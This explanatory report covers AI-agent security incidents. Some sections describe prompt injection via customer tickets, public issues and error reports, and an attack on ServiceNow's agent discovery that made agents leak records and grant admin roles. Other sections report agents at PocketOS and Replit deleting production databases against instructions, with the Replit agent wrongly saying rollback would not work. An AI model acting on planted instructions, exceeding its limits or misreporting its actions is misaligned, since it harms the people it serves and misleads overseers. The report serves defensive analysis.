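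The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. Supabase tested its warning against an attack it already knew about, in which a customer's ticket asked for confidential records. Tenet's text looked like technical advice from a trusted vendor, which the developer had asked the agent to follow. An agent may accept a request that fits its task even if it refuses obviously strange ones.

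Tenet's 85% is the most recent of these figures, but it applies to one well-designed attack on agents that could run commands. It does not measure how often the leading models of late 2026 resist prompt injection in general, and newer models may do better against the same text. They would still have to resist a very high share of attacks to protect a company. Willison is suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

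A short calculation shows why. If an agent resists each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *r*ⁿ

With *r* = 0.95, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but an agent that resists a text once will often resist it again. The attacker can vary the wording, though, and submitting another error to a public DSN takes almost no effort.

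### What read-only access and narrow scopes still prevent

Supabase argues that prompt injection follows from how language models interact with tools and is not specific to MCP. Supabase is right that no connector can make a model immune to prompt injection. Permissions can still limit the damage, but in the three cases their effect depended on the attack.

| Setting | Supabase ticket | GitHub issue | Sentry error report |
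|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only connector | Stops the agent from posting the data in the ticket | Stops the agent from opening a pull request | No help, because the agent only had to read the error |
| Access to one project or repository | No help, because the tickets and the credentials were in the same database | Keeps the private repositories out of reach | No help, because the private data was on the developer's computer |
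| Text from trusted authors only | Impractical, because customers write the tickets | Withholds the stranger's issue | Impractical, because any visitor's browser can submit an error |

Read-only access blocks the Supabase and GitHub attacks as the researchers carried them out. But the agent can still read confidential data at a stranger's request, and it could leak that data through another connector that can send email or request web pages. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. Its advice to use a development database with invented or disguised records offers stronger protection, because the agent then has no real customer data to leak.

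Read-only mode also has to work. Supabase's connector runs queries as a database user that has no permission to write, so the database itself refuses any change. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) describes a flaw in Anthropic's sample connector for Postgres, a widely used database system, that made it possible to bypass the connector's read-only restriction and run any database command. Anthropic had retired the connector in July 2025, but users were still downloading one package of it 21,000 times a week when Datadog published its findings in August.

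For Sentry, the useful limits are in the coding tool, which can ask the developer before it runs a command or run the agent in a sandbox with no passwords or internet access. Either measure would help even if the agent accepted the false report as entirely true.

A more thorough remedy would keep strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions. Replying to gregnr, the forum user tptacek proposed using one model context to read support tickets and another to query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Supabase recommends CaMeL, a more developed version of this idea in which a quarantined model handles the untrusted data and a privileged model controls the actions. Developers who build their own agents can use this design, but tptacek noted that Cursor used a single context for everything.

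Connector makers can supply some of the information a safer host would need. The June 2026 code of GitHub's connector includes a package for attaching information-flow labels to tool results. Such labels can record whether data is private or came from an untrusted source. A host could use them to stop an agent from copying private code into a public pull request, but it would have to check them before each call.

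## PocketOS and Railway: a database deleted with an over-broad token

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. The agent had found an access token that allowed far more than its owner realised, and used it on Railway, the cloud service that hosted the database. There was no attacker, and nobody had planted text for the agent to read.

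### The deletion and the weekend that followed

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X the next day. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used to test changes separately from the production environment that customers use. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where Railway keeps a database's files. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent Railway a single request that deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

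When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and can get it wrong. The agent also cited a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so it went against the rule's intent but not its wording. Later in the post, Crane draws the sounder conclusion that instructions to a model are advisory and that limits have to be enforced in tokens and in the services that accept them.

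On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, so every booking and new customer since then was missing. He spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who no longer had a PocketOS account.

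On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by then. Crane had blamed Cursor as well as Railway, because Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production systems. Cursor's approval settings partly determine whether it asks before running a command.

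Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April 2026 that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also dates it to 24 April. Some reports give 25 April instead. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday, and the same article puts the incident one day after an announcement of 23 April.

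### Railway's four levels of access

Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of PocketOS's services) through Railway's command-line tool. Railway's token page did not warn that the token could also delete volumes. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known this. Crane describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited permissions.

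Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees that this token had the maximum possible access, but points out that Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway's *Public API* documentation still listed the same four access levels in early December 2026.

| Access level | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
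|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user may do, in every workspace | Yes, and this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace, the area a team shares | Yes, if it was for PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Probably, if it was for production, but not if it was for staging |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has approved for an outside application | Probably only with an administrator's scope |

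The three kinds of token that users create by hand work in different parts of Railway but apparently allow the same actions there. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Scytale, a company that collects evidence for security audits, told its customers in September 2026 that Railway tokens had no permission scopes and inherited the access of whoever created them. OAuth tokens are more restricted. According to an answer on Railway's forum, they need an administrator's scope to delete a service, a check that personal tokens skip.

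Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited to one environment, but right that nobody could create an ordinary token just for managing domains. The lack of such a token casts doubt on Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed". If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, even a project token would have needed access to production, where it could probably have deleted the volume too. OAuth could have restricted access more narrowly, but Railway designed it for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

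Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required. A user gets the broadest token by selecting "No workspace" in a menu, which sounds like less access. Railway (2026) had described this weakness three months before the incident, when it introduced OAuth login in January 2026 and wrote that people creating tokens by hand had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

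Crane also warned customers against Railway's remote MCP server, which the company was then promoting to users of coding agents, saying it used the same authorisation model. That seems to be mistaken. According to Abdelwahab, users log in to the MCP server through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects it can reach, and its tokens are short-lived. But Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". PocketOS's agent did not use the MCP server. It sent its request straight to Railway, and a safer MCP server cannot prevent that while a powerful token is stored in a file.

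### Why only the dashboard had an undo

Railway had solved part of this problem eight months earlier. In August 2025, it gave customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with one click (Railway, 2025), but only if they had deleted it in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. Railway already knew of the danger, since a week earlier it had joked about "AI nuking databases" in its *Changelog #0251* (2025) while launching its first MCP server.

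The agent deleted the database through Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to Railway. Railway's dashboard uses the same API. A customer, sungkhum, asked about the deletion on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Railway replied that every deletion in the dashboard went through a path with a grace period, while the agent had called an operation without one.

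Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out an authenticated request immediately. This is reasonable when the caller is a script written and tested in advance. An agent composes its requests as it works, so one bad output can cause a deletion nobody planned. Abdelwahab accepts that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API.

Railway's other protections did not cover this request either. Customers could review a batch of changes in the dashboard before any took effect, and Railway's built-in agent had to submit destructive operations for the same kind of review. The Guardrails feature let administrators block other workspace members from certain actions, but in April 2026 it covered only public domains and network proxies.

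### Why the backups seemed lost

Railway lets customers schedule backups of a volume. PocketOS's backups disappeared together with the volume, and Crane found the reason in Railway's documentation, which included the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane argues that a copy stored with the original is not a real backup. Such a copy can still help if a faulty update leaves wrong data in the volume, but not if the volume itself is deleted.

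Abdelwahab instead says that the agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and everything that belongs to it, and that this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site in case hardware fails or it loses a data centre, whether or not a customer has scheduled backups.

Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used to restore the database, or whether the volume's own backups had survived, so the recovery does not prove that Crane misread the documentation. The recovery was also slow. By Crane's count, more than 30 hours passed after the deletion and Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. News of the recovery came about three days after the deletion, and by then the rental firms had gone a weekend without their records.

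### What Railway has changed since

Railway quickly made two changes. In *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, it announced that volumes deleted through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, like those deleted in the dashboard. Abdelwahab reports that Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups. Both changes apply to every customer automatically.

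Abdelwahab also promised to revisit how users choose a token, to make each token's access obvious. Railway has done much less on this promise. In early December 2026, the menu option "No workspace" still produced the broadest token, although the documentation describes it as the broadest and tells users not to share it. No headline in Railway's *Changelog* from June to mid-November announces a token limited to particular operations.

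Railway's main improvement came in November, when it began letting administrators see every workspace token, find out who created it and revoke it (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). Previously, only a token's creator could do so. The change helps teams find forgotten tokens, but the PocketOS token was an account token, and the announcement mentions only workspace tokens.

Old tokens are especially dangerous because they can keep working after the task they were made for is finished. About four years before the incident, an anonymous customer asked Railway to let tokens expire, in a forum post called *Add expiration for tokens*. Railway marked the request as "Planned", and it still had that status in May 2026.

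On 21 October, Railway invalidated all user sessions and tokens for a different reason. An attacker had broken into its systems, and Railway was trying to contain the damage, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Part of the attack also depended on an over-broad credential, this time one of Railway's own. Railway meant it only for completing software builds, but an internal system accepted it as proof of a trusted client, and the attacker used it to read the stored histories of other builds, some of which contained customers' secrets.

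Railway has also improved recovery for cases where an agent destroys records inside a database without deleting the volume, which the 48-hour delay does not cover. In May 2026, it introduced point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment, and by September customers could run it from the command line, according to Railway (2026).

### Which single change would have prevented the loss

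The best candidate is the 48-hour delay that Railway added afterwards. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so almost all of that time would have remained. PocketOS could have restored the volume itself, and the rental firms would have had a short interruption instead of a weekend of reconstruction. Only Railway could have made this change, and it had already built the feature for the dashboard. It extended the delay to the API within a week of the incident, which suggests the work was not difficult.

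A token restricted to domains would have worked even better here, because Railway would have refused the deletion outright. But Railway would first have had to divide its API into separate permissions, and each customer would then have had to choose the right ones. The delay also protects customers who choose badly. Its drawbacks are small. Railway has to store the data for two more days, and a customer who wants something erased immediately has to wait.

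Crane asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as approval by email or text message. If Railway's API had only returned a request to confirm, the agent could have sent the confirmation as easily as the deletion. Approval through a separate channel might well have saved the database, but it would also hold up scripts that delete temporary volumes at night, when nobody is there to approve. Delaying the deletions instead lets those scripts run as before.

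PocketOS could have reduced the risk without Railway's help. Deleting the token after use, or keeping it where the agent could not read it, would have stopped this deletion, but a company has to do this for every token on every developer's machine. A daily backup with another provider would have been more dependable. It would not have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS would have been missing at most a day of records, instead of three months, while it waited for Railway. Crane now advises other customers not to rely on Railway's volume backups as their only copy.

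This makes Railway mostly responsible for the missing safeguard, but not solely responsible for the damage. PocketOS left the token where the agent could access it and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Crane has consulted lawyers, and the contracts will largely determine who must pay for such a loss.

### Replit's separation of test and production data

Nine months earlier, an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, had also deleted a customer's live database. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. That error is another reason to be cautious about the explanation PocketOS's agent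 gave.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. The code freeze had been only an instruction to the model, whereas separate databases keep live data out of the agent's reach even when the model doesn't follow instructions.

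PocketOS already had separate test and production environments, and its agent was working in the test environment. But the account token worked in both, so the separation did not protect the production data. Replit could more easily fix this kind of problem because it supplied both the agent and the database. At PocketOS, the agent came from Cursor, the model from Anthropic and the database hosting from Railway, and the token that connected them was in a developer's file.

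## ServiceNow: agents that could call one another by default

ServiceNow supplies nearly all the parts that PocketOS got from separate companies. Large companies use its software to handle internal requests, such as a laptop repair or a question about pay. Its AI product, Now Assist, which ServiceNow (2026) renamed ServiceNow Otto in July 2026, adds agents that handle them. ServiceNow makes the agents, the chat assistants where people use them, many of their tools and the database they change, so it was well placed to see how its defaults would combine. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that several of these defaults together let a user with very little access exploit an administrator's agents.

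### The settings that let agents find each other

Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a task alone pass part of it to another agent, even if nobody has placed the two in the same workflow. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, found that discovery depended on three settings, all on by default.

The language model behind the agents had to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and both supported it. The agents also had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow grouped them automatically when an administrator published them to the same chat assistant. Finally, each agent's "discoverable" setting had to be on, and ServiceNow turned it on when an administrator published the agent.

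Administrators decided to publish each agent, but the agents could use one another by default. Costello writes that many administrators did not know the underlying mechanism existed. That mechanism includes the Orchestrator, which ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes as a coordinator that routes requests from one agent to others.

ServiceNow was more cautious about other companies' AI platforms. According to its documentation, those platforms can discover a customer's ServiceNow agents only if an administrator turns on a separate setting.

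### How a ticket could bring in a more powerful agent

Costello tested discovery using two agents that ServiceNow shipped with the product. One reads support tickets and categorizes them. The other, the Record Management agent, can read, create and update records. Costello made both available only to an administrator, then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket containing instructions for an agent.

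When the administrator ran the first agent on the ticket, it tried to follow the instructions but lacked the tools. The Orchestrator then brought in the Record Management agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

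The attack resembles the one on Supabase's connector, which also began with a customer's ticket. But the ServiceNow agent that read the ticket could do little harm by itself.

By default, a ServiceNow agent acts with the rights of the person who started the conversation. This is sensible when people make requests for themselves, because the agent can't show them anything they couldn't open themselves. It is dangerous when the agent reads text from someone with fewer rights. ServiceNow's access rules blocked the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket but allowed an agent acting for the administrator to copy it.

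Suppose a team has *n* agents. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ stand for the sets of actions that each agent's tools can perform, and *U* for the actions open to the person who started the conversation, text planted in a ticket can potentially trigger anything in

(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ) ∩ *U*

The formula does not include the rights of the person who wrote the text. Without discovery, the text could trigger only *A*₁ ∩ *U*, where *A*₁ belongs to the agent that read it. Because of discovery, adding one powerful agent to a team makes every other agent in it more dangerous, even if the others stay the same.

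The attack also required tools that ran without approval. ServiceNow lets an agent's builder put each tool in supervised mode, which requires a user to confirm the action first. An override that makes supervised tools run autonomously was off by default, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, so customers who supervised all their powerful tools had some protection. Costello recommends supervising powerful tools and splitting agents into small teams that each handle one task. Splitting them reduces the number of sets in the formula.

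### ServiceNow's answer and its documentation

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug, and told The Hacker News (2025) that it was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni had a commercial interest in publicising the risk, since it announced a product for detecting such attacks on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025), but ServiceNow confirmed how its agents behaved.

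ServiceNow did not improve its documentation for the discoverability switch. In May 2025, *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* defined a discoverable agent as one that is "invoked when matched with a user's utterance". Its successor, *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, used the same words in March 2026. Administrators who read either page learn that a user's request can start the agent, but not that another agent can.

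The instructions for publishing an agent have the same gap. ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, updated four days after AppOmni's announcement, tells administrators to choose which chat assistants can use the agent but doesn't mention that this choice also puts the agent in a team. In September 2025, ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent* had described only the benefits of collaboration between agents, namely better results with fewer calls to the model.

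ServiceNow's advice on supervision was better, but its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* had already recommended supervised mode in September 2025. AppOmni does not say which pages ServiceNow changed in response to its research, so a clearer warning may exist elsewhere, though an administrator would need it most next to the switch itself.

### Which defaults have changed since

ServiceNow has announced no change to discoverability or automatic teams, and its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* for Australia, the 2026 release, list none. It has instead tightened the rules on who can start an agent and which rights the agent receives.

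Since December 2025, people who build agents have had to choose which of the user's roles an agent may inherit, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee. ServiceNow calls this role masking. An agent that categorises tickets no longer has to inherit the administrator role when an administrator starts it. In AppOmni's tests, masking could have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator. It might not have protected the confidential ticket, because an agent that manages records needs some permission to read them.

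On new instances (an instance is a customer's own copy of the platform), the Australia release also stops users from starting an agent that has no access rule of its own. Existing customers who upgrade keep the old behaviour, which lets users start such agents, unless an administrator opts in to the change, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*. The change would not have stopped the ticket attack on any instance, because the administrator was entitled to start both agents. ServiceNow warns customers not to confuse these access rules with limits on what a running agent can do.

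Another default became looser in December 2025, when installing a Now Assist product began to turn on some AI functions, agents and workflows automatically. ServiceNow lists them in *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*. Many only summarise or draft text, but the list also includes agents, such as one that suggests business risks. Existing customers get each feature when they upgrade, unless an administrator has already turned it on or changed its roles. An upgrade can therefore turn on new agents without an administrator's decision, while the stricter access rule requires one.

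### The shared secret behind CVE-2025-12420

ServiceNow responded very differently to another problem Costello found, now listed as CVE-2025-12420. The problem began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employees can use it to order equipment or file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot has to check that the outside program is genuine, which it can do with a secret string. It also has to identify the employee who is writing, which it does through account linking, a feature that matches the employee to a ServiceNow account.

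According to AppOmni, ServiceNow made two mistakes when it extended this system to AI agents. First, it shipped the new connections with the same secret on every customer's instance, so anyone who learned the secret could use it against any customer with those connections active. Second, account linking accepted an email address as proof of identity, without a second check such as a code from an authenticator app. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator.

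AppOmni considers the risk from these two mistakes alone fairly small, because the outsider could send messages but not see the replies. Agents made the flaw critical because, through the same connection, an outsider could start any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one no administrator had published to a chat assistant. ServiceNow had included the Record Management agent with every installation of its agent software, and one of that agent's tools could create records in any table. Costello used the agent to create an account with the administrator role.

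Supervised mode did not prevent this, because human approval protects a system only if the system correctly identifies the approver. The supervised tool asked for confirmation, but ServiceNow's software accepted the outsider as the administrator, so the outsider could also give the approval.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the Record Management agent. Customers hosted by ServiceNow didn't have to do anything, while those running the software themselves had to install an update. ServiceNow disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.

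The fix also removed one of the two agents used in Costello's ticket test. That made the test harder to repeat, but customers can build agents that are just as powerful, and the discovery settings stayed the same.

### Why one was a setting and the other a flaw

Neither the possible damage nor the type of weakness explains the difference. Both problems could give an attacker the administrator role. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) records that ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which would describe a ticket-sorting agent with an administrator's rights equally well.

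A better explanation is that CVE-2025-12420 broke the platform's own rule that nobody should be able to act as an employee without proving their identity. An email address is very weak proof. In the ticket test, by contrast, each check worked as designed. The administrator was allowed to start the agents, the agents received the administrator's rights, and discoverable agents in the same team could find each other. MCP's maintainers make a similar distinction with their list of intended behaviours.

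Customers also had more control over discovery than over the shared secret. They could separate their agents or supervise the tools, but they had not chosen the secret and had little reason to suspect that other customers had the same one.

This reasoning justifies the feature better than it justifies the default. The customer also had a rule, which stopped the ordinary user from reading the confidential ticket, and the agents got around it even though no administrator had chosen to let them work together. ServiceNow could have kept discovery but required an administrator to turn it on, as it does for outside platforms. Customers would have lost some convenience, because they would have had to enable cooperation between their agents themselves.

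How ServiceNow classified each problem also determined who had to deal with it. ServiceNow repaired the flaw for the customers it hosts, but each customer has to learn of the risk from the discovery settings, regroup its agents and decide which tools need supervision.

### Known exploitation

Neither problem is known to have harmed a customer. ServiceNow told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone exploited CVE-2025-12420 before the fix, and CISA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) also lists exploitation as "none". No attack through agent discovery is publicly known.

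ServiceNow had a security incident in June 2026. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* that someone had apparently abused a bug in one of the company's programming interfaces to reach customer data. No public information connects that bug to agent discovery or to CVE-2025-12420.

Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, disclosed that in a 2025 test, an internal security team got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. In *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, Cross (2026) attributes the result to the agent's permissions rather than a failure of the model.

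## Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: stolen access to office accounts

An attacker who holds the right access token does not need to trick an agent. In August 2025 and again in early 2026, attackers stole the tokens that an AI tool used to reach its customers' office software. The first theft may have exposed records at more than 700 organisations. In the second, the attackers used one employee's Google account to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications.

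### What a vendor keeps after one login

When an employee logs in to a work account and approves an AI tool through OAuth, the tool's vendor typically receives two tokens. The access token gives the vendor access to the account but often expires within hours. The refresh token lets the vendor get new access tokens without asking the employee again, and it can work for months or until someone revokes it. The vendor stores both on its own servers so the tool can keep working when the employee is away.

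This is standing access, which means it lasts from a single approval until someone or something ends it. A thief who copies a working token can use it without logging in, so a strong password and a code sent to the employee's phone give no protection. Only the token's scope and the service's own permissions limit what the thief can do.

When a vendor holds tokens for many customers, one break-in can expose all of those customers. A company that runs a remote MCP server can accumulate tokens in a similar way.

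### How attackers took Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their customers and sales.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its page for security notices, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, and used Salesloft's own GitHub access tokens to search for secrets. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud service, and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers first got into the GitHub account. The later summary by Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, does not explain this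 either.

The attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including support cases, user records and sales opportunities. Google's researchers concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to find more credentials. The attackers searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain passwords because customers sometimes paste them in.

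Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The publication reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected by early September. The number that lost data probably lies between these figures, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some companies that lost data may not have disclosed it.

The damage also varied. Proofpoint, a security company, confirmed that an intruder had viewed some information in its Salesforce account but found no evidence that this had affected its products or internal network.

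### Why Salesforce and Google cut the connection

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. At the time, Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe.

That turned out to be wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its office suite for organisations. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. Larsen and colleagues stress that, within each company, the tokens opened only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift.

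On the same day, Salesforce announced that it had disabled every Salesloft integration, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. Salesloft had found no malicious activity in its other integrations and called the step a precaution. Salesforce restored the other integrations on 7 September but kept Drift disabled, Salesforce Ben reported. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

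Salesforce and Google both accepted valid tokens without being able to tell whether Drift or a thief was presenting them, though neither company's own platform had a flaw. By late August, nobody could be sure which tokens the thief held. Blocking the whole integration was crude but reasonable while the investigation continued, even though customers lost the use of products that may have been safe.

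OAuth made one part of the clean-up easier, because Salesloft was able to invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the central keys that Drift used to identify itself to other services. But some customers had connected Drift with API keys that they managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel those, so it had to ask each customer to revoke them at the other service.

Restricting access by network address might have stopped much of the theft. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. The attackers connected from elsewhere, often through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have refused those connections. Salesloft's sister company Clari now recommends this kind of restriction in its notices, but the customer has to set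 it up.

Salesloft's own changes were mostly internal. It improved its logging, reduced staff privileges, shortened sessions on internal systems and stopped using personal access tokens to reach its code on GitHub. These measures make another theft less likely, but customers still have to trust Salesloft to store their tokens safely.

### From a presentation tool into Vercel

Context.ai, a small AI company, released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's statement of 19 April 2026. Vercel itself was not a customer.

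The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which closing its servers had not cancelled.

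According to Vercel (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker then decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often contain passwords and API keys. Vercel at first identified a limited subset of affected customers, and later found a small number of additional accounts.

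The public record is weakest on how the attacker got from the token to the employee's whole Google account. An OAuth token does not normally let its holder log in as the user. Context.ai's statement does not list the permissions that "Allow All" granted, and Vercel's bulletin does not mention them. Access to the employee's email might have let the attacker reset passwords for other accounts, but neither company has said this happened.

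Each company also emphasises the other's part in the breach. Context.ai points to Vercel's OAuth settings, which appear to have allowed the broad grant. In its bulletin, Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai and does not discuss those settings. The accounts are compatible, and the attack needed weaknesses at both companies.

Another default, in Vercel's own product, determined what the attacker could read. Environment variables could be read back later unless customers marked them "sensitive". Vercel called the unmarked ones "non-sensitive", even though some held real credentials. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, reports no evidence that the attacker accessed variables marked sensitive. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults for environment variables and an overview of them for each team. It closed the incident on 16 October.

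### Employee consent and administrator consent

Google Workspace lets administrators decide what happens when an employee tries to connect an app that nobody at the company has reviewed. Google's help page lists three options:

- The employee can use any third-party app, which may request any of that employee's data that the administrator has not restricted.
- The employee can use apps that request only a name, email address and profile picture for signing in.
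- The employee cannot use any such app until an administrator configures it.

The first option was still the default in June 2026, two months after the Vercel breach became public. Vercel has not said which option it used, but the default would have allowed what Context.ai describes. The second option would have let the employee sign up for the Office Suite without giving its agents access to email or files.

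Strict blocking can hide which apps employees use. Kaczorowski (2026), in *The wrong way to block "Sign in with Google"*, argues that this is worse than letting them sign in with Google. Kaczorowski runs Oblique, which sells access-management software, but the objection is a good one, because an employee who can't sign in with Google may create a separate password that the administrator never sees. Allowing sign-in but requiring approval before an app can access data avoids most of this problem.

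Administrator consent would have done much less against the Drift theft. Salesloft told administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce after the breach, which indicates that administrators already managed those connections. They had approved a genuine product from a known vendor, and the attackers stole the tokens afterwards. Requiring administrator approval reduces the number of vendors that hold a company's tokens, but it does not make those vendors harder to break into.

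Salesforce and Microsoft have both moved towards administrator consent, though neither did so because of these breaches. Salesforce told administrators in *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) that from September it would block most users from apps that nobody had installed for the whole organisation. According to Salesforce Ben, the company published this plan on 18 August, before Salesloft disclosed the Drift theft, during a separate campaign in which attackers tricked Salesforce users.

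Under the first change, which Microsoft announced in June 2025, employees could no longer by default approve third-party apps that read files and sites, and had to ask an administrator. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* extended the rule to email and Teams content that autumn. A further update, due for completion by July 2026, added eight more permissions, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*. Organisations that had written their own consent policy were not affected.

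| Service | Can an employee connect an unreviewed app by default? | What happens to earlier approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Yes, including access to the employee's own data | They continue unless an administrator blocks the app or restricts the service |
| Salesforce | Mostly no, since September 2025 | They continue, except for apps that use a login method designed for separate devices |
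| Microsoft 365 | Not for files, sites, email or Teams content, under Microsoft's managed policy | They continue, according to Microsoft's 2026 notice on email permissions |

The last column matters most for standing access. Salesforce and Microsoft restricted new approvals but let existing ones continue. A copy of Microsoft's notice published by the IT firm itelio confirms this for Microsoft. This approach avoids breaking tools that people rely on, but it also lets a token from a forgotten experiment keep working after a change that would have blocked its approval.

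Google made a smaller change to the consent process in January 2026, when it let users of certain apps in Google Chat choose which data to share instead of having to accept or refuse the whole list (Google, 2026). This helps careful users, but not those who would have selected everything anyway.

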